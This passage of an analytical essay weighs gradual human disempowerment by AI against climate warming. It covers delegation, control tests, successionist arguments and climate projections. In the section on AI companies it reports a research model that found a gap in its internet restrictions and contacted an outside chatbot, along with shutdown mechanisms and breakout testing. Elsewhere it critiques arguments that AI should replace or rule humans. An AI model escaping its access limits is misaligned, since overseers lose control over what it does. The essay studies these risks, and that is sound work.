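The evidence that people are losing skills is still slight. In a Microsoft survey that Krook discusses, 319 office workers described 936 times they had used AI. Those who trusted the AI more reported less critical thinking. But the workers were estimating their own effort, and people can put less effort into a task without losing the ability to do it.

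Krook's assumption that AI has good intentions also weakens the argument. Most people want to make some of their own decisions, so an AI that cared about their interests would sometimes withhold advice, as a good teacher does. People are more likely to gradually become helpless with products that companies design to be convenient than with an AI that cares about their interests.

### What the gradual scenarios leave out

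Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like these treat people as onlookers. The paper, which appeared in August, examines Kulveit and colleagues' scenario and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and criticises Krook more briefly. It finds several causal steps missing:

- *Negative feedback*: in these scenarios every reaction makes the problem worse, and none slows it down.
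- *Interpretation*: people respond to what they believe is happening, as when a rumour causes a run on a sound bank. A widely believed forecast of disempowerment might therefore help to prevent it.
- *Mobilisation and conflict*: people who lose work or freedom may organise against AI, and people whose incomes depend on AI may organise to defend it.
- *Lock-in*: early decisions about laws, standards and designs can be hard to reverse, so different first choices could lead to very different futures.
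- *Divergence between countries*: the United States, the European Union and China have different institutions, and AI will not spread through them at the same speed or in the same way.
- *Attachment and reactance*: some people will grow fond of AI companions. Others will feel that AI is limiting their freedom and will try to win it back, a response that psychologists call reactance.

Jedlička's historical examples of resistance include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička accepts that the direct impact of these revolts was often short-lived, so they are evidence that people resist but not that resistance succeeds. Hollywood writers did better in 2023, when they went on strike partly over AI and won limits on its use. But they won because the studios still needed writers, and Kulveit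 and colleagues expect that kind of dependence to disappear.

Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that an AI-run security force could suppress a revolt, but Jedlička finds their answer too brief. It also applies only to the late stages, when the state has such a force. Serious resistance would probably begin earlier, while employers still need workers and governments still need soldiers. People have a good chance of reversing their loss of influence if they notice it while their strikes and votes still have some effect, but they may have none if prosperity hides the loss until the army no longer needs soldiers.

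Some of the missing steps make disempowerment more likely. Lock-in would make a bad arrangement harder to undo, and attachment to AI would give it millions of human defenders. Divergence between countries could work either way, because a country that kept people in charge would be an example for others to copy but would have to compete with countries that hadn't. Jedlička concedes much of this, acknowledging that some paths may still end in disempowerment, that a failed uprising can strengthen those in power, and that past escapes from technological traps don't guarantee another. The critique is therefore a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could happen.

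Another objection is that ownership could replace wages as a source of power. If citizens held shares in the AI companies, they would gain from automation and could vote at shareholders' meetings. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's argument that owning capital is not enough to keep power in a period of fast growth. The English landed aristocracy was powerful when the Industrial Revolution began, but still lost power to entrepreneurs. The warning is fair, but the aristocrats lost power to other people, and many of their descendants stayed rich.

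AI might also help. A loyal AI adviser could warn people that they were losing influence and help them to organise, and Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing AI delegates to represent people's interests. But an equally loyal adviser might correctly tell the head of a company that the company will fail unless it replaces its staff. If every company follows that advice, everyone may end up worse off. The advisers would solve the problem only if they also helped people to reach and enforce an agreement.

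### When delegation becomes loss

Airline passengers trust pilots with their lives. Most passengers couldn't fly the plane, and they can't overrule the crew in mid-air. This loss of power shouldn't worry them, because they can take the train next time, investigators can examine the crew's mistakes, governments can change the rules, and new pilots are always in training. *Who's in Charge?* likewise treats deferring to an AI as harmless in itself. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) rejects the idea that every worker or citizen should be able to do unaided whatever they now do with AI.

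A better test is whether people can still revise or end the arrangement. It builds on Sienicki and Sienicki's condition for keeping power. In practice, the test requires that people can find out that something is wrong, some institution has the authority to act, the machines obey that institution, and the country can withstand the consequences of stopping them.

Suppose a city lets an AI run its traffic lights. If engineers can go back to fixed timers within an hour, causing only some queues, the city has only delegated a job. Now suppose a country has let AI run its hospitals for thirty years and has no doctors left. If it switched the AI off, patients would die, and new doctors would take a decade to train. The country has lost a serious amount of power, but perhaps not permanently, because it could train doctors while the AI went on treating patients.

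*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes the decline as a series of steps. Institutions come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they delegate more. People's skills then decay until they can no longer contest decisions, and the loss becomes irreversible. The hospital example casts doubt on the last step, since people can relearn skills if they have the time and the will. The loss would be permanent only if something kept them from relearning. For instance, AI systems might control the medical schools, or voters might repeatedly refuse to pay for doctors they don't seem to need.

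A human dictator with obedient AI systems would pass the test, so it can show whether humanity has kept its power but not whether that power is fairly shared. The test is also hard to apply when people could end an arrangement but don't want to, because they may be content with it or the AI may have persuaded them to keep it.

### Delegation and shutdown at AI companies

AI companies are a good place to look for early signs, since they have the newest models and strong reasons to use them. AI writes over 75% of Google DeepMind's production code, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT about DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026). But about 88% of changes still need a human to steer or contribute, and a person checks every change before release. People also choose the research directions, design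 the experiments and diagnose training problems.

The share of changes that staff handed over completely rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. Two figures are not enough for a forecast, but the share would reach half in about spring 2030 if it kept rising by the same number of percentage points each month, or by early 2028 if it kept growing by the same percentage.

DeepMind surveyed 12 senior staff and found no significant speed-up in its research overall. In November its head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was more enthusiastic. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports that he attributes the recent leap in models' abilities to AI's help in building them. He also promised to keep human oversight because of the danger of losing control. Faster research wouldn't in itself reduce people's control, but it would leave them less time to check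 what the AI had written.

OpenAI's staff have already had to stop their own models. In August 2026 the company announced that it had paused some of its work for two weeks. This was its first such pause over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In September a research model found a gap in the restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, a monitoring system detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run didn't stop automatically as it should have. Staff were confused about whether to stop it, and someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused work on its most capable models again, until 1 October.

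In November OpenAI introduced a central system called Control Room. Before a model produces any output for a research job, the software that runs it must check that the job still has permission, so stopping the job doesn't require the model's cooperation. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that output ends within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop, and that all jobs lose permission if Control Room itself fails. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now also trains its frontier models without live internet access and tests the barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to break out.

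This is good evidence that people can still switch off a model in a laboratory. However, the 35 seconds start only when somebody, or a monitoring program, decides to stop the job, and in September that decision was the slow part. The pauses were also less disruptive than a shutdown might be for a society, because no hospital or power station depended on the models in training. They were also short, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that neither OpenAI nor its rival Anthropic is stopping development. Anthropic argued that its own safeguards prevent behaviour that might require such a pause.

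### Can AI talk people out of objecting?

Being able to stop a machine is of little use to people if it has persuaded them not to. Krook cites Hinton, who compares a very intelligent AI to an adult who can get a three-year-old to do almost anything. Krook also mentions a study in which people preferred a chatbot's legal advice to an expert lawyer's.

Hinton was describing machines much more intelligent than people, and those who preferred the chatbot's advice may just have found it clearer, so neither is evidence that AI can talk people into giving up control. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to test how well the newest systems can sway people's emotions, write persuasively and invent ideologies. These tests should include influence that people don't notice, because it is harder to resist than an open argument, which opponents can hear and answer.

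### Measuring a decline

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and how complicated laws have become. These figures would be useful, but most measure how much AI does rather than how much influence people have lost. For example, a board of directors might let AI make 90% of its decisions but keep its influence by reversing any it disliked.

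Employment figures could also fail to show a loss of human influence. *Who's in Charge?* predicts that people will probably face competition from teams of humans and AI assistants before competition from AI systems alone. If those teams won because they were more efficient, but the assistants distorted their users' judgment, important work could drift away from human values while many people still had jobs. Sienicki and Sienicki represent human agency as a number from 0 to 1, but only as shorthand, and the number doesn't show how influence is distributed among people.

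More direct evidence would come from recording whether people can still overrule AI or manage without it. Regulators could count attempts to overturn AI decisions on loans, benefits or medical treatment, and note how many succeeded, how long they took and what they cost. Hospitals and power companies could practise running without AI for a day each year, as hospitals already test their emergency generators. If fewer attempts succeeded each year and better AI decisions did not explain the drop, or if the practice days became too dangerous to hold, human influence would be declining even if incomes were rising.

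To detect a loss of influence across a whole country, researchers could compare what voters want with what the government does. A widening gap would not be enough to show that AI was the cause, because lobbying and party loyalty can also cause one. The evidence that AI was the cause would be much stronger if the gap grew most in the areas of government that had handed the most work to AI, and if electing a different party no longer narrowed it.

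## Whether losing dominance would be bad in itself

Premise 3 is that the end of human dominance would be an existential catastrophe even if humans survived. We can test this premise by adding details to the comfortable world under AI rule. People there have lost their influence over every large question but have lost nothing else. They live to 120 in good health and choose their own work, friends, partners and religion. Machines called the guardians decide the laws, the size of the population, what happens to the climate and whether anyone settles other planets. The guardians have governed kindly for two hundred years, and nobody can overrule, remove or escape them.

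Not everyone finds this prospect alarming. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1970 that if people were lucky, computers might keep them as pets. Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, said in 2015 that people would want to be the family pet.

### Kind masters

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that the guardians' kindness would not make people free. The argument relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's version of republicanism, in which being free means having no master. For Pettit, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the interfering party to respect the other's interests as the other sees them. A tax inspector's interference is not arbitrary in this sense, because the inspector works under laws that voters can change. A slave owner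 may never interfere but still dominates the slave, who can marry or rest only because the owner allows it.

The guardians are like that slave owner. They have never closed a church or split up a family, but nothing could stop them if they decided to. By Pettit's definition, people under the guardians are unfree even when the guardians do nothing.

Sparrow considers whether such machines could be compatible with freedom if they asked people what they wanted and then did it. But Sparrow thinks citizens are free under a government only if they can check its power when its reasons fail to convince them, as a last resort by overthrowing it. People couldn't overthrow the machines, so the machines could stop listening to them at any time.

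The builders might instead have made the guardians unable even to want to act against people's interests. Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits, but doubts that anything with such fixed desires would be a genuine agent, or that people could impose them on a superintelligence. Fixed desires would also be dangerous, because people's idea of their own interests might change while the guardians' idea of them stayed the same.

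Luck (2024) replies in *Freedom, AI and God* that Sparrow's reasoning would also make it bad for God to exist. People could not vote out an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God, or meet God as an equal, so by that reasoning they should hope no such God exists, yet many people hope one does. Luck also points out that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents. Pettit himself once suggested that perhaps only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures" could sustain a republic free of domination.

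A republican could accept Luck's conclusion and hope there is no God. Or they could answer that God is good by definition, whereas the guardians' goodness depends on how well somebody built them. That difference matters a great deal in practice, but much less in the thought experiment, where the guardians really are kind.

Even if Sparrow is right about freedom, premise 3 requires a far greater loss. Most people in history have lived under a king, a landlord, a husband or an owner with arbitrary power over them. This was a serious wrong, but few would say it would have been almost as good if those people had never lived. A defender of premise 3 must make a similar claim about people under the guardians, whose lives are better than a serf's in nearly every other way. Sparrow, who calls superintelligent AI disastrous for human freedom, doesn't go that far, and allows that in some circumstances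 people should perhaps agree to become its pets.

### Depending on goodwill

People under the guardians might also feel insecure, because everything they have depends on the guardians continuing to wish them well. Sparrow expects these people to try to please the machines, as dogs and cats please their owners, and to find it hard to make plans while worrying about how the machines will react.

Even a small yearly risk that the guardians turn against people permanently becomes serious over long periods. If that risk is one in a thousand each year, the chance that they remain kind for a century is about 90%. The chance falls to 37% over a thousand years and to less than one in 20,000 over ten thousand years.

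Human rule is not obviously safer, since a yearly one in a thousand chance of a ruinous nuclear war would give the same figures. But people who govern themselves can sometimes see that they are doing it badly and replace those responsible, whereas people under the guardians could only hope to be ruled well. This is a good reason to want control as protection, rather than for its own sake. If people could be certain of the guardians' goodwill, they would no longer be insecure, but they would still lack freedom.

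### Making one's own history

People might also lose the chance to improve the world themselves. They eradicated smallpox, which was an achievement as well as a relief, but under the guardians such improvements would be made for them. They could still write novels and climb mountains, just as they still play chess although computers play it better, but nothing they did would affect the course of civilisation.

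People value running their own affairs, and some have given up a lot to do so. In 1958 France offered its African colonies a choice between a new association with France and immediate independence. About 95% of voters in Guinea chose independence, and France withdrew its officials and its aid. However, every other colony that voted chose the association. Colonial rule was nothing like the guardians' rule, so Guineans had other reasons to want the French to leave.

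Individuals can also shape their own lives without having any say over civilisation. Someone who raises a family and builds up a bakery has made a life of their own, whoever decides what happens to the other planets. The guardians leave people free to do this, so people lose only the chance to decide civilisation's course together. That is a real loss, but it seems too small to amount to most of the value of humanity's future.

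### Carlsmith's argument

A different argument for premise 3 depends on what the machines would do with the future. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith argues that it would be an existential catastrophe if AI systems permanently disempowered nearly all humans without anyone intending it. Carlsmith loosely defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the paths civilisation could realistically take. There is no particular reason to expect systems that gained power in ways people did not intend to use it well.

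Carlsmith, like Russell, doubts that greater intelligence alone would make a system want what is right. Other grounds for hope include the chance that intelligent agents would find it useful to cooperate, or that the AI systems would be conscious and happy. Carlsmith finds these harder to judge and does not examine them in depth.

The word "unintentional" matters because Carlsmith thinks sharing power with AI may be right, but wants people to choose it deliberately, knowing what they are doing. Carlsmith worries that people will lose control before they are wise enough to choose between possible futures, and denies that the point is some "deep right to power" over the systems people build. If the guardians happened to build an excellent future, people would have been reckless and lucky, but by this definition there would have been no existential catastrophe.

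Power-seeking isn't necessarily harmful, either. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that a leading theorem about it defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, which a system could want in order to help people.

### Machines as children

The roboticist Hans Moravec welcomed the prospect of machines taking over, and called them humanity's "mind children". *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994) describes a first stage in which robot companies do all the work and pay taxes that support humans in a long, comfortable retirement. The retired humans would be much better protected than people under the guardians, because only humans would vote, engineers would build the law into the companies' motives, and law-abiding companies would act together against any that broke it.

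But Moravec did not expect this stage to last. In *Superhumanism*, Platt's 1995 interview with him for Wired, Moravec predicted that unsupervised machines in space would outgrow those on Earth and eventually want the planet for themselves. He did not think humanity would survive that for long, but he saw robots as a continuation of humanity, and no more its extinction than children are the extinction of their parents' generation. When Platt asked about people who didn't want such progress, Moravec said that they would get used to it and that nobody would have to buy a robot.

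Under the guardians, no human generation would ever again have a turn at running things. This differs from the way parents lose power over their children, because the children then get their turn. No one calls that a catastrophe, even when frail parents come to depend on their children entirely. The freedom not to buy a robot is weak protection, because millions of separate purchases could produce a world that none of the buyers would have chosen.

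The economist Robin Hanson defends the comparison of AIs to descendants in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023). He argues that if some of our descendants live in space and others on Earth, each group may favour its own side once both exist, but people today have no general reason to be hostile to either. He thinks the same goes for human and artificial descendants. This argument works only if AIs would be descendants in a sense that matters. People born in space would presumably still love their friends and feel pain. A machine that wanted only to compute digits of pi would have human makers, but it would inherit nothing from them that a parent might hope to pass on.

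Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks succession to AI or AI-enhanced humans is inevitable. He gives four reasons in Patel's *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview: nobody can decide for humanity as a whole, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent things will in time gain resources and power. These are reasons to expect succession, but they don't show that it would be good.

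Sutton sees designed intelligence as the next great stage of the universe after stars, planets and life. He feels that people can choose whether to be proud of the machines as their offspring or horrified by them. He warns people against feeling entitled to have things their way because they were here first, and notes that most people have never had much influence over nations or atom bombs anyway.

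Patel replies that kinship is not enough, because the Nazis were human too. If people knew that the next generation would be Nazis, they would worry about handing it power. Patel thinks people should try to give AI good values, as parents do with children, without planning everything it will do. Sutton doubts that there are values everyone can agree on, but he thinks any change should be voluntary. If it must be voluntary for each new generation, the guardians don't meet his condition, because nobody can ever vote them out.

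### Shiller's case for replacement

Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, goes further than Sutton and argues that humans should arrange their own extinction once they can create artificial beings with much better lives. Shiller assumes that people will be able to build minds like their own in every way that matters morally, and to leave out vices such as cruelty. The argument has four steps:

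1. It is wrong to make future generations much worse off for a small benefit to ourselves, even if our choice also changes who is born. Shiller's example is global warming. People who pollute for profit can't excuse themselves by saying that those who suffer would otherwise never have existed.
2. There is no clear dividing line between refusing to make the future worse and choosing to make it better. So people should also greatly improve the future when the cost to themselves is comparatively low.
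3. Human lives are far from ideal. People age, fall ill and hurt one another, and the resources that support them could support better lives.
4. Humanity should therefore let artificial beings replace it over the generations, with the last humans living in comfort among their successors.

Shiller rules out force and suicide, and would accept keeping a small number of humans for diversity. On this view, the guardians are wrong to devote so many resources to people.

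The argument is weakest on the cost to people now alive. If they care deeply about human life continuing, ending it is not a small sacrifice, so step 2 doesn't apply. Shiller regards this attachment as a bias, like favouring one's own race. But racism wrongs existing people, who are entitled to equal treatment, whereas a being nobody has created has no obvious claim to be created. Shiller accepts that sceptics may treat the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions.

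Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that creating artificial successors could also benefit present people by making their lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after ours. That is a reason to create successors, but not to give them power that nobody can take back.

### Lovelock's electronic successors

The scientist James Lovelock was known for his warnings about the climate and for the Gaia hypothesis that life and the Earth together keep the planet habitable. In 2019, he predicted that "cyborgs" would soon succeed humans as the most intelligent beings on Earth. By this he meant beings made of engineered materials that would design and build themselves, starting from today's AI. Euronews (2019) reports that he expected them to remain dominant once established.

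In *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (Nautilus, 2020), an extract from his book *Novacene*, Lovelock writes that people would be no more in charge of the cyborgs than a pet is of its owner. He adds that cyborgs might put humans on display, as Kew Gardens in London does with plants. He thought people should feel proud as well as sad about losing their dominance.

Lovelock was calm about losing dominance because he thought the cyborgs would share humanity's biggest problem. In BBC Science Focus' *James Lovelock*, he says the greatest threat to life on Earth is overheating, from human activity now and from a slowly brightening Sun over hundreds of millions of years. The cyborgs would need a cool planet too, so they would have to help keep it cool for their own sake. For Lovelock, then, overheating was a worse danger than losing dominance.

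The cyborgs' self-interest may be more reliable than kindness, but it's not clear that it would protect people. Plants help to cool the Earth by taking carbon dioxide out of the air. Lovelock says humans contribute more through their intelligence, which beings thousands of times more intelligent would not need. He also suggests that the cyborgs could reflect sunlight with mirrors, which they could presumably do without human help. In the *Novacene* extract he says only that they will need organic life "initially at least".

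### Other animals

Animals might be better off if humans were not in charge. People have driven out many wild animals and keep billions of farm animals in poor conditions. Someone who gave a pig's pain the same weight as similar human pain could not assume that human dominance should last. If the guardians closed the factory farms and let forests grow back, that person might well think the world had improved.

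But machines might not treat animals any better. AI systems that needed land and energy would take forests as readily as cities. Even an AI that cared about animals might not protect them, because wild animals suffer a great deal. Shiller thinks the idea that people should free resources for artificial beings by removing all animal life from the Earth is about as plausible as the idea that they should do so by replacing themselves. Humans have been cruel to animals but have sometimes changed course, as when most countries gave up commercial whaling.

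The objection from animals undermines the idea that humans ought to be dominant, but it also supports Sparrow's complaint. If it is bad for cattle that people can treat them however they like, it would presumably be bad for people if machines could do the same to them.

The same concern could apply to machines. If they could think and feel, people who could switch them off at will would be their masters. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports Sutton's view that treating powerful AI systems as mere slaves would be unethical. Carlsmith thinks some systems might have a just claim to political rights. A republican would then want humans and machines to be able to check each other's power, so that neither dominates. Sparrow sees a deep tension between AI freedom and human freedom, and takes it as a reason not to build such machines.

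### Whether the successors would be worth having

The case for welcoming successors assumes that they would have experiences. Moravec told Platt that if a robot says it is conscious and seems conscious, nobody can prove that it isn't. But nobody could prove that it is, either. Companies train today's language models on huge amounts of human writing about feelings, so the models could talk convincingly about them without having any. Shiller accepts that it is very reasonable to doubt whether people could ever know if such a system is conscious. If the guardians felt nothing, they could fill the galaxy with copies of themselves without any of them enjoying it.

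Some invented numbers show what is at stake. Let a future run by humans be worth 1. Let a future run by machines be worth 10 if they have experiences and decent values, and 0 if they don't, and let *p* be the probability that they do. If people hand over control for good without knowing which it is, the expected value is 10*p*. If they find out first, and hand over only to machines that deserve it, the expected value is 10*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 9*p*. The share of value lost by handing over in ignorance is therefore:

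*share lost = (1 − p) / (1 + 9p)*

The loss is about 29% of what people could have had if *p* is 20%, and about 91% if *p* is 1%. It exceeds half whenever *p* is below one in eleven. The calculation leaves out any losses from waiting and assumes that people could eventually find out. But it shows why even someone who thinks machines could run a future ten times better than ours might want humans to stay in control for now.

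Moravec, Sutton and Shiller all say that the change should not be made without people's consent. Even if one generation freely voted for the guardians, its grandchildren would have had no vote and could never hold a new one. People today, by contrast, can amend constitutions they did not choose.

Lack of consent could make a takeover wrong without making it an existential catastrophe. Someone who secretly swaps a neighbour's old car for a better one has done something wrong, but the neighbour ends up with a better car. Premise 3 concerns how much of the future's value is lost, so showing that a takeover would violate people's rights is not enough to establish it.

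### Bostrom's and Ord's definitions applied

Whether the guardians' rule would be an existential catastrophe depends on what they do with the rest of the future. Bostrom's definition concerns the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life, and Ord's concerns the potential of humanity and any new moral agents it creates. The rows of this table do not differ in how well people on Earth live or how little power they have.

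| What the guardians do beyond Earth | Under Bostrom's definition | Under Ord's definition |
|---|---|---|
| They are conscious, respond to moral reasons and build a flourishing civilisation | Not a catastrophe | Probably not, because they count as part of "humanity" |
| They feel nothing and grasp no moral reasons, but create vast numbers of happy beings who are not moral agents | Probably not, if the guardians count as intelligent life | Probably yes, because neither they nor the happy beings count as part of "humanity" |
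| They turn the other planets into computers for calculating pi | Yes | Yes |
| They keep people on Earth and leave the rest of the universe empty | Yes, if people or good successors would otherwise have settled it; otherwise probably not | Yes, if people would otherwise have settled it and lived well there; otherwise probably not |

Ord's definition is harder to apply than the table suggests, because he deliberately doesn't specify how to measure potential. Carlsmith describes the difficulty in a footnote. If potential means the best future still open, then the guardians have not destroyed it, since they could still choose to build that future, however unlikely that is. If potential means the expected value of the future, then merely learning that the universe is smaller than people thought could be an existential catastrophe. The table assumes that potential depends on what the guardians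 are likely to do.

Humans have lost their dominance in all four rows, but only the pi computers are clearly a catastrophe under both definitions. So losing dominance is not enough by itself to make premise 3 true.

### Dominance as a means and as an end

People might value dominance for its own sake, because of the freedom and the ability to shape their own future that go with it, or as a way to protect other things, such as their lives and a good future for their descendants.

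The thought experiment suggests that dominance, or at least having no master, has some value in itself. But losing it would be an existential catastrophe in itself only if self-government made up most of what is good in humanity's future. In that case, a world full of healthy, loving and inventive people ruled by machines would be worth little more than an empty one. That is hard to believe, and neither Sparrow nor Carlsmith argues for it.

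The case for human dominance as a means to other ends is much stronger. As long as humans can prevail over machines, they can correct their own mistakes, including mistakes about which machines to trust. If they lost that ability now, nobody would yet know whether their successors would be conscious or decent, so even people who would welcome the right successors have a reason to oppose the loss.

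This version is enough for the argument against ranking warming first. If AI could permanently remove people's ability to correct their mistakes, while warming would leave them that ability, AI might be the greater threat even if dominance had no value for its own sake. But premise 3 would then have to be weakened to the claim that losing dominance would probably be a catastrophe, given how little people know about what would replace them, rather than that it would be one whoever took over.

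Valuing dominance as a means also limits what counts as a distinct threat. Extinction and misery are already on the list of dangers, so the additional danger is that people live on in reasonable comfort while machines waste the rest of the future. How much that matters depends on how much one values the distant future and whether humans would have used it well. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today and their grandchildren would have little to fear from the guardians beyond the loss of self-government, and might reasonably worry more about the deaths and hunger a hotter climate could cause.

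## What warming threatens

Premise 4 is that warming does great harm but leaves humans dominant, and is unlikely to be existential. Testing it means estimating how much carbon people will emit, how much warming that carbon will cause, and how much damage the warming will do. *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord's 2024 talk updating *The Precipice*, divides the problem this way. Researchers now have fairly good estimates of emissions and warming. They know much less about damage, especially above 3°C, and most of the argument that warming could be existential concerns what might happen at those temperatures.

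### How hot it is likely to get

The *Emissions Gap Report 2026* from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) projects warming of 2.8°C above pre-industrial temperatures by 2100 if current policies continue, according to the Mail & Guardian (2026). The projection falls to 2.6°C if countries fully carry out their pledges and then keep up similar efforts, and to about 2.1°C if they also meet their net-zero targets. The world has already warmed by roughly 1.4°C.

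UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) gives the earlier projections:

| Projected warming by 2100 | 2024 report | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policies | 3.1°C | 2.8°C | 2.8°C |
| Pledges fully carried out | 2.6–2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C | 2.6°C |

A change of method accounted for 0.1°C of the improvement in 2025. Geo News' *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) attributes the worse outlook in 2026 to the United States' withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and to upward revisions of past emissions. Health Policy Watch reports that projected warming under current policies has still dropped by about 1°C since 2015.

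Emissions are still at record levels, but they are growing more slowly. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) puts average growth at 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and 0.8% a year since 2016. Warming continues despite the slowdown, and every five years of carbon dioxide emissions at today's level add about 0.1°C to peak warming.

Warming could also exceed these projections. OKO.press' *ONZ* (2026) notes that UNEP gives the 2.6°C figure at 66% probability, which in UNEP's usual practice means a two-in-three chance of staying at or below it. Geekweek's *ONZ bije na alarm. Ziemia osiągnie punkt bez powrotu w tym stuleciu* (2026) reports a 10% risk of passing 3.4°C. If current policies carry a one-in-three chance of exceeding 2.8°C and a one-in-ten chance of exceeding 3.4°C, the chance of at least 3°C by 2100 is roughly one in four. Small differences between projections mean little, since a separate UNEP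 report in September put warming under current policies at 2.6°C, according to Argus Media.

### Climate sensitivity and its upper tail

Much of this uncertainty is about *climate sensitivity*, the warming that would eventually follow if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Ord explains that doubling it would add only about 1.2°C if nothing else changed. The rest of the warming comes from feedbacks. For example, warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat.

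Each doubling adds about the same amount of warming, so a simple formula gives a good approximation:

*eventual warming = S × log₂(C ÷ 280)*

Here *S* is the sensitivity, *C* is the concentration of carbon dioxide in parts per million (ppm), and 280 ppm is the pre-industrial level.

| Sensitivity | Eventual warming at 560 ppm | Eventual warming at 700 ppm |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5°C | 2.5°C | 3.3°C |
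| 3°C | 3.0°C | 4.0°C |
| 4°C | 4.0°C | 5.3°C |
| 5°C | 5.0°C | 6.6°C |

The full warming takes centuries, so temperatures in 2100 would be lower than these. But the same emissions could lead to very different climates.

High climate sensitivity matters most for extreme outcomes, because damage probably rises faster than temperature. Suppose there is a 90% chance of 3°C of warming, which does 5 units of damage, and a 10% chance of 6°C, which does 100. The unlikely case contributes 10 units to the expected damage, compared with 4.5 from the likely one. The imbalance would be even greater for extinction, because the chance that 3°C would kill everyone may be close to zero.

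For about forty years, scientists thought climate sensitivity was likely between 1.5 and 4.5°C. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, narrowed the likely range to 2.5–4°C. It also put the chance that sensitivity is below 5°C at 95%.

Luke Kemp, a Cambridge researcher who studies the collapse of societies, thinks the risk of extreme warming is still alarming. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) and *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* (Kemp, 2023) both give an 18% chance that doubling carbon dioxide would cause more than 4.5°C of warming. This is hard to reconcile with the IPCC's new range. If there is a two-in-three chance that doubling causes between 2.5 and 4°C of warming, and the rest is split evenly above and below that range, about 17% is left for everything above 4°C. The chance of more than 4.5°C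 should then be nearer 10%, which is still a serious risk. The 18% figure fits the old range much better.

### What about 3°C would do

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many people 3°C would kill. Kemp and colleagues cite a review of 2,143 papers on climate and health, of which only 189 discussed more extreme effects or the risks from famine, migration and conflict. They add that models rarely include adaptation, such as changing crops or installing cooling. It is unclear whether existing estimates are too high or too low, because they tend to leave out both famine and war, which would raise the number of deaths, and adaptation, which would reduce it.

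The number of people who would be exposed to extreme heat is easier to estimate. Today about 30 million people, mostly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast, live where the annual average temperature is above 29°C. Kemp and colleagues calculate that some 2 billion could by about 2070. Their scenario assumes fast population growth and high emissions. Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, call those emissions implausible because they assume a world that still relies heavily on coal in 2100 and has no climate policy. But the scenario reaches 2.8°C of warming in about 2070, and UNEP projects the same warming for 2100 under current policies. The heat is therefore plausible about thirty years later than in the scenario, though the number of people exposed may differ.

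The 2 billion are people exposed to such heat, not forecast deaths or refugees. Rich people in the Gulf already live with it by staying indoors, which a farm worker in the Sahel can't do. If one in ten of those exposed moved away, there would be 200 million migrants. Whether they could move would depend on borders and money as much as on temperature.

Low-lying islands have less room to adapt. UNEP expects 5 to 10 centimetres of sea-level rise by 2050 to double flooding across the Indian Ocean and the tropical Pacific, and it warns that for small island states "the collapse of habitability has already begun", according to Health Policy Watch.

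Economic projections look much milder. Burgess and colleagues cite losses of about 2 to 15% of world GDP in 2100 for warming of 2.1 to 3.5°C. They add that even in the IPCC's most pessimistic economic scenario, GDP per person more than doubles in most countries by 2100. Someone whose income doubled and then fell by 15% would still be 70% richer than today.

These averages can hide a great deal of suffering, because the poorest countries produce so little of the world's output that several could be ruined without much effect on global GDP. *Reply to Burgess et al* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022), by the *Climate Endgame* team, also objects that economic models of climate damage have well-known flaws, and that relying on likely losses is a poor way to manage the risk of unlikely ones.

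### From a hotter world to collapse

Kemp and colleagues define a global catastrophe as the loss of a quarter of the world's population, more than 2 billion people, together with severe disruption of systems such as food supply. Such a catastrophe would be much worse than serious harm to people worldwide, but it would not be existential if the survivors could recover. The paper describes several ways warming might lead to such a disaster or worse.

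**Crop failure.** In the four main maize-growing regions, the chance of losing more than 10% of production in a given year rises from 7% at 2°C to 86% at 4°C, according to a study that Kemp and colleagues cite. Such losses would push up food prices everywhere, and people who already spend most of their income on food could starve. The world would still have enough to eat, because much of the maize harvest now goes to farm animals and fuel, and governments could redirect it to people. But they might ban exports instead, which could turn a modest global shortage into a famine in countries that import their grain.

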